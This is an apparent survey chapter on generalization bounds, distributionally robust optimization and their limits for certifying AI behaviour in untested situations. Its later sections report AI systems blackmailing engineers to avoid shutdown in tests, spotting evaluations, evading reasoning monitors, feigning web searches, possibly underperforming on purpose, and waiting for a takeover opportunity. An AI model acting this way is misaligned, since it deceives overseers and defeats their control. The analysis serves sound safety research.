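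In general, there may be no usable limit on the training length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for C-RASP, a simple programming language closely related to Transformers. No algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with two layers. Such a program can accept only those strings that encode a whole-number solution to a given equation. On strings too short to hold the smallest solution, it behaves exactly like a program that accepts nothing, and no algorithm can tell for every equation whether a solution exists. For Transformers that calculate with a fixed number of bits, there is a limit, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

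Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, account for both string length and sampling error in these fixed-precision networks. They show that if two such networks agree on all strings up to some length C, they agree on all strings. The guarantee is weaker for a learner that sees only a random sample of strings. If those strings are long enough and the learner's error rate on them is at most ε, its error rate on random strings up to any greater length is below 3ε.

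Using longer training strings can help far more than adding more strings. With two symbols and C = 20, training on strings of up to 20 symbols multiplies the number of examples needed by about a million, while training on strings of up to 40 multiplies it by less than two. In experiments with ordinary gradient training, Henry and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested on strings five times as long as those in training. But the constants in their formulas are still too large to give realistic numbers for any particular model.

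These theorems also idealize the learner. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner finds the simplest rule that fits the data, and Henry and colleagues analyse learners that find a perfect fit by exhaustive search or by guess and check. Gradient descent may find a different rule. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

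The restriction on the correct rule is easiest to justify when people already know the rule. For addition, we can write down the procedure for carrying digits and count the states it needs. The training strings cannot establish how many states the rule needs, because a more complicated rule that gives different answers on longer strings would fit them equally well.

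## Distributionally robust optimization and the size of shift it certifies

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) reduces the assumption about the new distribution to a number: how far it may be from D. The distributions within that distance form the *ambiguity set*, and the distance is the set's *radius*, r. The method trains a model f to make its worst average loss over the whole set as small as possible:

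minimize over f: the maximum of E_D′[loss of f] over all D′ within distance r of D

The same maximum, computed for a trained model, works as a certificate. If the new distribution belongs to the set, the model's average loss on it is no higher than this maximum. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to 1958 research on inventory management. Which distributions the certificate covers depends on the radius and the distance measure.

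### Sets based on KL divergence

One common choice is the set of all D′ with KL(D′‖D) ≤ r. The maximum over this infinite set has a *dual form*, a minimization over a single positive number t:

max E_D′[loss] = min over t of { t·r + t · ln E_D[exp(loss/t)] }

The right side is an average under D alone in which high losses count far more than low ones, and t controls how much more. The change-of-measure inequality from the PAC-Bayes proof, applied to loss/t, shows that the left side is never larger than the right. The two are equal because, except in extreme cases where t shrinks to zero, some D′ in the set reaches the limit. That D′ multiplies each example's probability by a factor proportional to exp(loss/t). *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes this kind of protection as control over a model's highest losses.

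Under the 0–1 loss, all mislabelled photographs have the same loss, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. The worst-case error rate R′ is then the largest value with kl(R′‖R) ≤ r, where R is the error rate under D and kl(R′‖R) is the divergence between two coins with biases R′ and R. The table gives the results for two classifiers whose error rates under D we know exactly.

| Radius (nats) | Worst-case error if R is 1 percent | Worst-case error if R is 0.01 percent |
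|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 | 36 percent | 16 percent |
| 4.6 | 100 percent | 57 percent |

The limit reaches 100 percent at 4.6 nats because 4.6 is ln(1/0.01), the KL divergence between D and a distribution that contains only the photographs the first classifier gets wrong. Accuracy under D gives limited protection, because at a radius of 1 nat, making errors a hundred times rarer only reduces the worst-case error rate from 36 to 16 percent.

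A KL set excludes any distribution D′ that gives positive probability to something with zero probability under D, because the divergence is then infinite. If D contains only daytime photographs, no radius is large enough to cover a distribution that includes night photographs. If one photograph in 1,000 under D shows a night scene, restricting D to those photographs gives a distribution ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, away. A set that large gives no useful guarantee for a classifier with a 1 percent error rate.

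Training against a KL set may not change the classifier. The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error, up to 100 percent, so a classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) makes this criticism of classification with *f-divergences*, a family of measures that includes KL, and concludes that the method produces a classifier that simply fits the training distribution.

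### Sets based on the cost of moving examples

The *Wasserstein distance* between D and D′ is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving probability from example to example. Someone has to choose the cost c(z, z₀) of moving an example z₀ to z, such as the distance between two images in pixel values. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use this dual form:

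max E_D′[loss] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γ·r + E_D[φ(z₀)] }, where φ(z₀) = max over z of { loss(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) }

An opponent may replace each example z₀ with a worse one z, but a penalty of γ·c(z, z₀) is subtracted from the resulting loss. One direction of the proof follows from the definition of φ, which implies that loss(z) is at most φ(z₀) + γ·c(z, z₀) for every pair of examples. Averaging over the pairing of D with D′ that has the smallest average c shows that the expected loss under D′ is at most E_D[φ] + γ·r.

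This set does contain distributions with new support, so it can cover photographs unlike any under D. The amount this adds to the bound depends on how steeply the loss can change. If the loss never changes by more than L per unit of transport cost, then with γ = L the penalty for moving an example is at least as large as any resulting increase in loss, and the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus L·r. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a certificate this way from a verified value of L, assuming covariate shift.

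For deep networks, L can be very large. The 0–1 loss has no finite L because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two labels. Suppose a tenth of the photographs are correctly labelled but lie 0.1 units from that boundary. Moving them all across it is an average shift of only 0.01 units over all the photographs, so a radius of 0.01 allows at least 10 percentage points of extra error.

The choice of cost function also affects which shifts count as small. Darkening a photograph of a cat changes every pixel, so it counts as a large shift in pixel distance, although a person still sees the same cat. Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, notes that taking the logarithm of a variable such as income can change a Wasserstein distance but not the KL divergence, and prefers KL partly for this reason.

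### Radius for sampling error and radius for real shift

Nobody knows D exactly, so practitioners often center the ambiguity set on the sample. Part of the radius must then cover the difference between the sample and D, and this part shrinks with more data. For the error rate of one fixed classifier, sampling error corresponds to a KL radius of about ln(1/δ)/n, which is 0.0003 nats for 10,000 photographs at 95 percent confidence.

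A Wasserstein set that must contain all of D needs a much larger radius. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), which derives Wasserstein certificates for deep networks, when the dimension d is large, the required radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d) with the number of examples N. For MNIST's 784 pixels, halving the radius would take 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) times as many images. Real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so the true rate is probably better, but covering the whole distribution is still much harder than estimating one error rate.

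The rest of the radius has to cover the difference between D and the distribution met in use. More training data cannot determine this part, since the same sample is compatible with any future. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) states that engineers usually treat the radius as a design parameter. Researchers have tried to choose it more systematically:

- *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) bases it on an estimate of how likely the features are to shift.
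- Li (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, proposes settings for cases where someone already knows the size or direction of the shift.
- Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, estimate how much shift to expect and build prediction sets that tolerate it.
- *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses a radius by checking how often the certificate holds on separate batches of data. If no radius on its list is large enough, it keeps doubling the largest one.

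The last method was tested on a purchasing problem with demand between 0 and 1. At the maximum radius of 1, the set contains every possible distribution of demand, and the fully protective decision is to order the maximum amount. The certificate is then always correct but doesn't help the buyer decide what to order. A smaller radius is justified only if future shifts resemble those in the batches.

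A radius computed from training data alone would avoid this dependence, but the evidence for one is weak. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a shift penalty of this kind and reported a correlation of 0.716 on synthetic data but only 0.084 on real data, where the confidence interval included zero.

### Certificates for neural networks

Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to be robust to the distributions in a Wasserstein set. For each training image, they used gradient ascent to look for a nearby image that maximized the loss minus γ times the squared distance from the original, then trained the network on the altered image. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, this objective has only one maximum. Their choice of γ met this condition for 98 percent of the training images. The network still classified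 at least 99 percent of the ordinary test images correctly.

The certificate that Sinha and colleagues plotted stayed above the estimated worst-case test loss and was almost tight near the level of robustness reached in training. But the plot leaves out the term for sampling error, so it does not show a complete certificate for the population. They concede that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. They focused on small to moderate shifts, such as changes to an image that people cannot see.

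Weber and colleagues wanted certificates for large networks that don't assume a limit on how steeply the loss changes. They measured shift by the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their bound needs only the mean and variance of the loss under D. By their formula, a known error rate of 1 percent can rise to about 5.7 percent at a radius of 0.1 and about 54 percent at a radius of 0.5.

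A Hellinger set can include distributions that put probability on new inputs, but only up to a limited share. When the new app supplies 5 percent of next week's prompts, the Hellinger distance is about 0.16. The certified limit then rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent, whereas the total variation bound for the same change is 6 percent.

Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99 percent confidence for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for two language tasks. They describe the ImageNet results as the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at that scale. They also generated 100,000 random changes in how common each category was in CIFAR-10 and in a set of Yelp reviews. The measured errors stayed within the certified limits, usually by a clear margin, which is expected because random shifts rarely produce the worst case.

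Their bound was much tighter in an experiment with coloured digits. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, so the classifier learned to rely on colour. The test images had the colours reversed. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets in different proportions, and the certified error closely followed the actual error because the new images were close to the worst possible ones for this classifier. They knew the distance between the distributions exactly because they had made the mixtures. For natural data, they consider estimating this distance largely an open problem.

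In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) certified a CIFAR-10 classifier against changes in colour, brightness and saturation. They measured distance by the size of the change instead of by pixel values, and randomly altered each image before classifying it. If two images differ by a small change, their randomly altered versions have similar distributions, so the classifier's average output must be similar for both. For brightness and saturation, they drew the random changes uniformly from a range of width a. An average shift of size r then lowers accuracy by at most r/a, so a shift of a tenth of the range lowers it by at most 10 percentage points.

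Another version, for colour shifts, keeps one randomly chosen colour channel of each image and discards the other two. Its certified accuracy was 87.1 percent for colour shifts of any size, because these shifts only rescale each channel and the method removes the effect of rescaling before the network receives the image. The certificate therefore relies on knowing the exact form of the shift. Rescaling colours cannot produce the new shadows and noise in a photograph taken at night, so under this distance that photograph is infinitely far from the daytime version. Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather to future work.

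More recent work has the same difficulty with large shifts. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of labels intended to include the right one with a stated probability. On ImageNet images with added corruptions, sets calibrated on clean images failed to reach that probability at every level of shift. Methods that allowed for a shift did better, but the median size of their sets grew steeply with the Wasserstein radius, and very large sets are of little use for classification.

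### How large real shifts are

Few researchers have compared a certified radius with measured shifts. Spini did so for an Oregon experiment that assigned access to public health insurance by lottery. Winning the lottery reduced the share of people with out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points. The effect varied between groups, so a different mix of people could cancel it. Spini calculated that cancelling it would take a shift of at least 0.327 nats in the distribution of six yes-or-no traits, if the effect for each type of person stays the same.

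Spini then used census data to measure how much each state's eligible population differed from the people in the experiment. The last column below gives the result of applying the KL formula to those differences for a classifier with a 1 percent error rate.

| State | Measured KL divergence (nats) | Worst-case error of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 0.127 | 9 percent |
| Texas | 0.184 | 12 percent |
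| California | 0.360 | 18 percent |
| Vermont | 1.61 | 50 percent |

Even Oregon's eligible population was 0.127 nats from the experiment's participants, more than 400 times the radius that covers sampling error for 10,000 photographs. The census recorded five of the six traits, omitting health, and adding a trait cannot reduce the divergence. Spini found 24 states within 0.327 nats on those five traits, but only Oregon, Colorado and Washington would remain within that distance if including health doubled each state's divergence. The largest divergences may be partly due to small samples from small states. Photographs and prompts vary in far more than five ways, so their divergences could be much larger.

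On the new ImageNet test set, the best network's error rose from 17.1 to 27.8 percent. A KL set must have a radius of at least 0.035 nats to include a shift that raises error this much. The actual divergence between the original and new photographs could be far greater, or infinite.

Real shifts are rarely the worst possible ones of their size. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 replications of social science experiments at 65 sites. They predicted the result at one site from the data of another and checked how often the prediction interval contained the actual result. Intervals that assumed no shift missed it too often. Worst-case KL intervals reached the intended 95 percent coverage, but only with a radius calibrated from data that a researcher would not normally have. They were also much wider than necessary. Jin and colleagues got shorter intervals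 by using the observed change in participants' traits to predict the size of the unobserved change. They warn that this pattern may not hold outside carefully matched studies, for instance if one site recruits students and another middle-aged people.

Results for training are also mixed. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) cites evidence that DRO methods do not help with real shifts in tabular data. But *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) reports that training on red wines with a set that allowed only the inputs to shift improved predictions of white wine quality. Sets that allowed inputs and labels to shift together did not capture this change well, which suggests that the shape of the set can matter as much as its radius.

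### Groups named in advance

Another way to define the set is to list groups and allow only their proportions to change. The error rate on any mixture is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so it cannot exceed the highest one. For the model with error rates of 1 percent on English prompts and 20 percent on prompts in a rare language, the limit is 20 percent.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimize the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. In one task, the networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The other tasks were recognizing hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MultiNLI).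 The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task | Average, ordinary training | Average, group training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Group training worked well only with strong regularization or early stopping. Without these, the networks fitted nearly all their training examples, including those in the smallest group, so the highest training loss of any group was already close to zero. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was then 41.1 percent with or without group training.

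A held-out test could turn these measured accuracies into certificates. With 1,000 fresh test photographs from each of four groups, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give a margin of 4.7 percentage points that holds for all four groups at once with 95 percent confidence. The result covers every mixture of the groups and doesn't require choosing a radius. With only 56 photographs in a group, the margin for that group would be 20 points.

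This guarantee depends on having the right groups. Photos of birds against snow fit neither background, and a change within a group, such as a new species of waterbird, can raise that group's error rate. Sagawa and colleagues found that their method could still work when the groups were somewhat wrong, but they had to know in advance that the background might mislead the network.

### The case for stating a radius

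Supporters of DRO can fairly reply that every certificate makes some assumption about shift. Applying an ordinary held-out test bound to future data assumes a radius of zero, which is almost certainly wrong. DRO makes the assumed radius explicit, so others can dispute it.

Spini proposes reporting the size of the smallest shift that would overturn a conclusion, beside the estimate and its standard error. This avoids having to choose a radius. For example, a classifier with a 1 percent error rate stays below 5 percent error under any shift smaller than 0.041 nats. Someone who considers 5 percent acceptable can compare 0.041 nats with shifts measured elsewhere.

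A developer can also test a stated radius. In Spini's simulations, data on 116 people were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 0.13 nats in a few yes-or-no traits. The test requires no labels, so a developer could run it before knowing whether the model's answers were right. But it requires a sample from the new population, and it is much harder for photographs or text.

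The number can also be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) warns that a reasonable-looking choice, such as protecting every subgroup that makes up 20 percent of the data, can correspond to entirely implausible shifts. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that decisions become increasingly conservative as a general-purpose set is enlarged to contain the new distribution, and recommends using the known structure of the shift instead. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) still calls designing practically meaningful sets an open challenge.

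## What follows for AI systems in conditions that were never tested

A bound can cover conditions outside the sample if someone supplies an assumption that links the two. Distributionally robust optimization needs a radius, and length-generalization theorems need a limit on the complexity of the correct rule. Some writers on AI safety argue that nobody can supply such a link for an AI system that could do irreversible harm. Their argument has three premises:

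- Generalization bounds limit the average of a measured loss over the distribution that the sample came from.
- Nobody can safely sample the situations in which the system could do irreversible harm.
- No agreed assumption links the system's behaviour in the sampled situations to its behaviour in the dangerous ones.

If all three are true, no such bound certifies what the system will do in the dangerous situations.

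Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risk that advanced AI could kill everyone, applies this reasoning to training as well as testing. Developers cannot let a system try lethal actions and then correct it, so its good behaviour has to carry over from conditions in which people survive its failures. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Once a system can escape human control, its developers rely on it not to. They cannot check that it won't without risking its escape, and after a full loss of control they could not try again.

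Two systems that behave identically in every situation testers can sample get the same certificate, even if one would always reject the dangerous options in the situations they can't sample and the other would always take them. The certificate is therefore no evidence that a system is safe in those dangerous situations, but lacking a certificate for them doesn't suggest that it will fail there either. Carlsmith is confident that a best friend who has never had the chance to commit murder would not take it, and points out that engineers managed the moon landing without a failed attempt to learn from.

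Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That claim does not follow from the limits of generalization bounds without further premises about what training produces.

### Guarantees that do not assume i.i.d. data

Some guarantees in learning theory do not involve a sampled distribution, so the argument might seem not to apply to them. A famous one concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by combining the predictions of all possible computer programs. A program of k bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and after each symbol the method multiplies that weight by the probability the program gave to the symbol. No real computer can carry this out, but the guarantee is very strong.

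Suppose some program of k bits predicts the sequence perfectly. The combined predictor then gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, however long the sequence is, so its total log loss is at most k bits. Count it as an error whenever the predictor gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less. Its log loss grows by at least one bit with each error, so it can make at most k errors. If k is 1,000, it makes at most 1,000 errors in a billion predictions, or one in a million. This bound holds however the symbols depend on each other, and even if the sequence's pattern changes halfway through.

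But the bound does not limit when the errors happen. Suppose a rival program makes the same predictions as the correct one until a decisive moment and then gives a wrong answer. The data before that moment fit both programs equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays where it started. If the rival is three bits shorter, it has eight times the weight. If we ignore all other programs, the combined predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 8/9. This error adds about 3.2 bits to the total loss, and the bound allows 1,000. The predictor discards the rival only after failing at the decisive moment, though it may never make another mistake.

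A rival of this kind would usually be longer than the correct program, since it has to specify the exception, and a longer program has less weight. The concern is that a program able to reason about its own situation would not need a description of the decisive moment, because it could recognize when a wrong answer would have large consequences. Writers on AI safety call a switch from good to bad behaviour at that point a *treacherous turn*. Neural networks are not Solomonoff induction, and the example does not show that training would produce such a program. It does show that a predictor with a small total loss can still make one decisive error, even when removing the i.i.d. assumption has eliminated distribution shift from the mathematics.

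### When no single decision matters much

A limit on total error is enough if no single error does much harm. The researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers can then keep training the system while it is in use. When the inputs change, the system does worse until developers retrain it on the new inputs, but the total harm in the meantime stays small.

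Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, to at most about ρk√T. For a million decisions and k = 1, this is 1,000ρ, or an average of 0.001ρ per decision. With k = 100, the average rises to 0.1ρ.

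Theorems about *online learning*, in which a predictor learns from each decision, give bounds of this type when the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys). The loss of a neural network is not convex, so these theorems don't cover networks, and we expect the bound to hold for them only on the basis of experience.

In a low-stakes setting, nobody has to sample the important situations in advance, because the system can learn from them as they arise. But with k = 1, the same formula allows about 1,000 of the worst possible errors in a million decisions. That is acceptable if the worst error wastes an hour of someone's time, but not if it can't be undone. This approach also requires that the system be unable to interfere with its own retraining or seize resources faster than people can respond.

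Developers can make a setting closer to low-stakes by keeping backups, delaying large changes and requiring approval for them. This replaces an assumption about the system's motives with one about its surroundings, which people can inspect much more easily. A situation can still deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands, and retraining corrects those decisions only if the loss penalizes them.

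### Whether gradual progress supplies the link

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that Yudkowsky and Soares divide the world too sharply into "before" and "after". AI capabilities have grown continuously, and different skills reach human level at different times. Developers release successive generations of models, each with somewhat more autonomy, so they only have to generalize from the problems they have already met to the next one. If alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems act as people intend, stop working along the way, Barak expects the failures to grow with each generation and become obvious well before one could kill everybody. A critic quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* likewise concludes that continuous progress would give people more than one chance.

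The total variation bound shows how much this could help. Suppose that each month, new kinds of task make up 2 percent of an AI agent's work. If testers certify the agent only once, the limit on its error rate after a year is 24 percentage points above the original certificate. If they repeat the test every month, the limit is never more than 2 points above the latest certificate. However, those 2 points represent the new tasks, and the bound holds even if the agent fails at every one of them. Small steps therefore help a great deal when failures on new tasks are repairable, but not if the latest 2 percent includes the first opportunity to do irreversible harm.

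Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in reply to Barak. He argues that people can learn from the failures they observe at the start of the path, but a failure at the end kills them. Even if the path is smooth, they still have to generalize from one end to the other.

Another participant in the discussion gives an example of a gradual change that leads to an abrupt one. Suppose a system's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will make an attempt only when it estimates this chance at 23 percent. It behaves well for 22 days. Developers could try to provoke an early attempt by convincing it that its chance is five points higher than it is. It would then act on day 18, with an 18 percent chance of success. If its threshold were 99 percent, the same trick would provoke an attempt with a 94 percent chance of success. In practice, developers would know neither the threshold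 nor the system's estimate.

Barak considers this kind of patience unlikely. A model would have to hide its aims perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks, care about nothing short of a takeover, and be willing to wait for a later model to carry one out. Several companies' models would be running in many copies, and some copies would probably act too early and get caught. One critic responds that systems above a certain level of ability might hide reliably, while a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the weaker systems, which differ from the stronger ones in the respect that matters. Another critic accepts that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be too fast for several serious warnings to come first.

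In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something from experiments and failures before it. He also sees no need for a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow.

These are good reasons to expect useful warnings, and they considerably weaken the case that failure is inevitable. But the claim that failures will grow gradually and visibly is an assumption about future systems, and people in this debate disagree about it. Even if it is true, the warnings will help only if people act on them. Barak allows that people might explain the failures away, and Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time.

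### How far good behaviour carries over

Models often do well on inputs unlike their training data. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, another of Carlsmith's essays, compares AI motives with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would but can still be reliable enough for practical use outside their training distribution. Similarly, an AI system has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every conceivable one. *Broadening the training set for alignment* points out that it also matters how far those inputs lie from the training data.

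Good conduct can carry over to new situations too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to the digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the paper shows that training generalizes when it teaches models the reasons for good behaviour, in diverse contexts, instead of just the behaviour. This supports optimism about similar new situations, but such studies include only situations that researchers can safely create.

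A reliable way to predict how training generalizes could eventually support claims about how AI systems will behave in untested conditions. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, using 66 values that developers say they want. Narrow training affected behaviour in unseen contexts in unexpected ways. Predictions based on the model's internal activity were significantly better than those based on written descriptions of the values. But to rely on such a method in dangerous situations, developers would have to assume that it remains accurate there.

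### Tests that models recognize

Testers can simulate dangerous situations instead of creating real ones, for instance by giving a model a fake company network with an apparent opportunity to disable its oversight. If the model behaves well in n independent simulations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate in such simulations, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to real opportunities only if the model behaves the same way in them as it does in simulations.

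Models can now often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading companies scored highest in its family.

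Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found an even larger difference at OpenAI. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.38 percent of those from real ChatGPT traffic. The total variation distance between each test and real traffic is therefore at least about 0.935, which makes the total variation bound useless for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in tests. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each. However, much of the difference came from obvious cues such as exam-style questions, and texts can differ without affecting how safely a model behaves.

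The evidence on whether models do so is mixed:

- *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, reports that 24 percent of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's episodes on hazardous tasks were unsafe when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39 percent otherwise. Yet suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model guessed that it was in a simulation, noted that refusing might be the correct answer, and went ahead anyway.
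- Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 models with public weights and found only weak links between recognizing a test, changing behaviour and being controllable. Just one of 15 correlations was significant.
- Li and colleagues cite experiments that strengthened or suppressed the internal signals of test recognition. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation.

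When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results can also be hard to interpret, even without proof that the recognition changed them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research, and how well the models could tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. On three measures, the new model showed signs of recognizing a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in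 real traffic.

This replay method also predicts ordinary misbehaviour fairly well. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. But it can be badly wrong about how common a fault will be. One fault, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times more common after GPT-5.4's release than predicted.

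Rare disasters and new opportunities are harder to test for with replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. Old conversations also contain no examples of a model using powers that earlier models never had. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would produce such examples, but it could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

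Some situations may become impossible to simulate convincingly. Carlsmith gives the example of an input that developers cannot produce, the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. If a system waited to see those factors before misbehaving, testers could not fake them, because the system could check them by multiplying. Carlsmith also expects safe tests to become scarcer as systems improve, because a more capable system can find dangerous options in more places.

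### Evidence beyond error rates

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Li and colleagues describe tests of models as the main evidence in the AI industry's safety cases, but safety cases can also include other evidence. Each kind of evidence requires its own assumption.

| Evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The system lacks the ability to do the harm | Testers brought out its full ability, and it did not hold back |
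| Restricted access, approvals and monitoring stop harmful actions | The system cannot get around them |
| Its written reasoning contains no harmful plans | Any harmful plan would appear there |
| Its internal activity shows no sign of such plans | The tools recognize the signs, including in new situations |

The simplest argument is that the system is unable to cause harm. This covers dangerous situations without any claim about the system's motives, but it stops holding as the system's abilities grow, and a model that recognizes a test might deliberately underperform. Restrictions also become less reliable as abilities grow, because a system that is better at finding security flaws is harder to contain.

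Written reasoning is useful evidence today. Williams and colleagues think it generally reveals a model's intent, but warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their aims. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that models evaded monitoring of their reasoning after training on text that described the monitors. The digest also mentions a tool that translates internal activity into ordinary language. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed that the model had recognized tests without mentioning it. The tool can therefore find thoughts that the model's output leaves out, but this does not show that it finds all of them. Carlsmith adds that very advanced systems may think in concepts that people cannot understand.

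Carlsmith's own proposal combines several kinds of evidence. Developers would first establish that a system follows instructions on safe inputs, and then that it is not faking this to mislead them. They would still have to show that it follows instructions on dangerous inputs, but they could look for ordinary causes of failure without the system trying to hide them. Finally, they would make sure that the instructions themselves rule out harmful behaviour, which Carlsmith expects to be comparatively easy.

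Generalization bounds can support parts of such a safety case. For example, testers could plant sabotage in 10,000 randomly chosen pieces of an AI agent's work and count how often a monitor misses it. If it misses none, the exact binomial limit certifies with 95 percent confidence that it misses at most 0.03 percent of sabotage planted in the same way. The limit doesn't cover methods the testers never thought of, which a capable system might choose, so there the safety case would have to rely on how the monitor works or on what the system cannot do.
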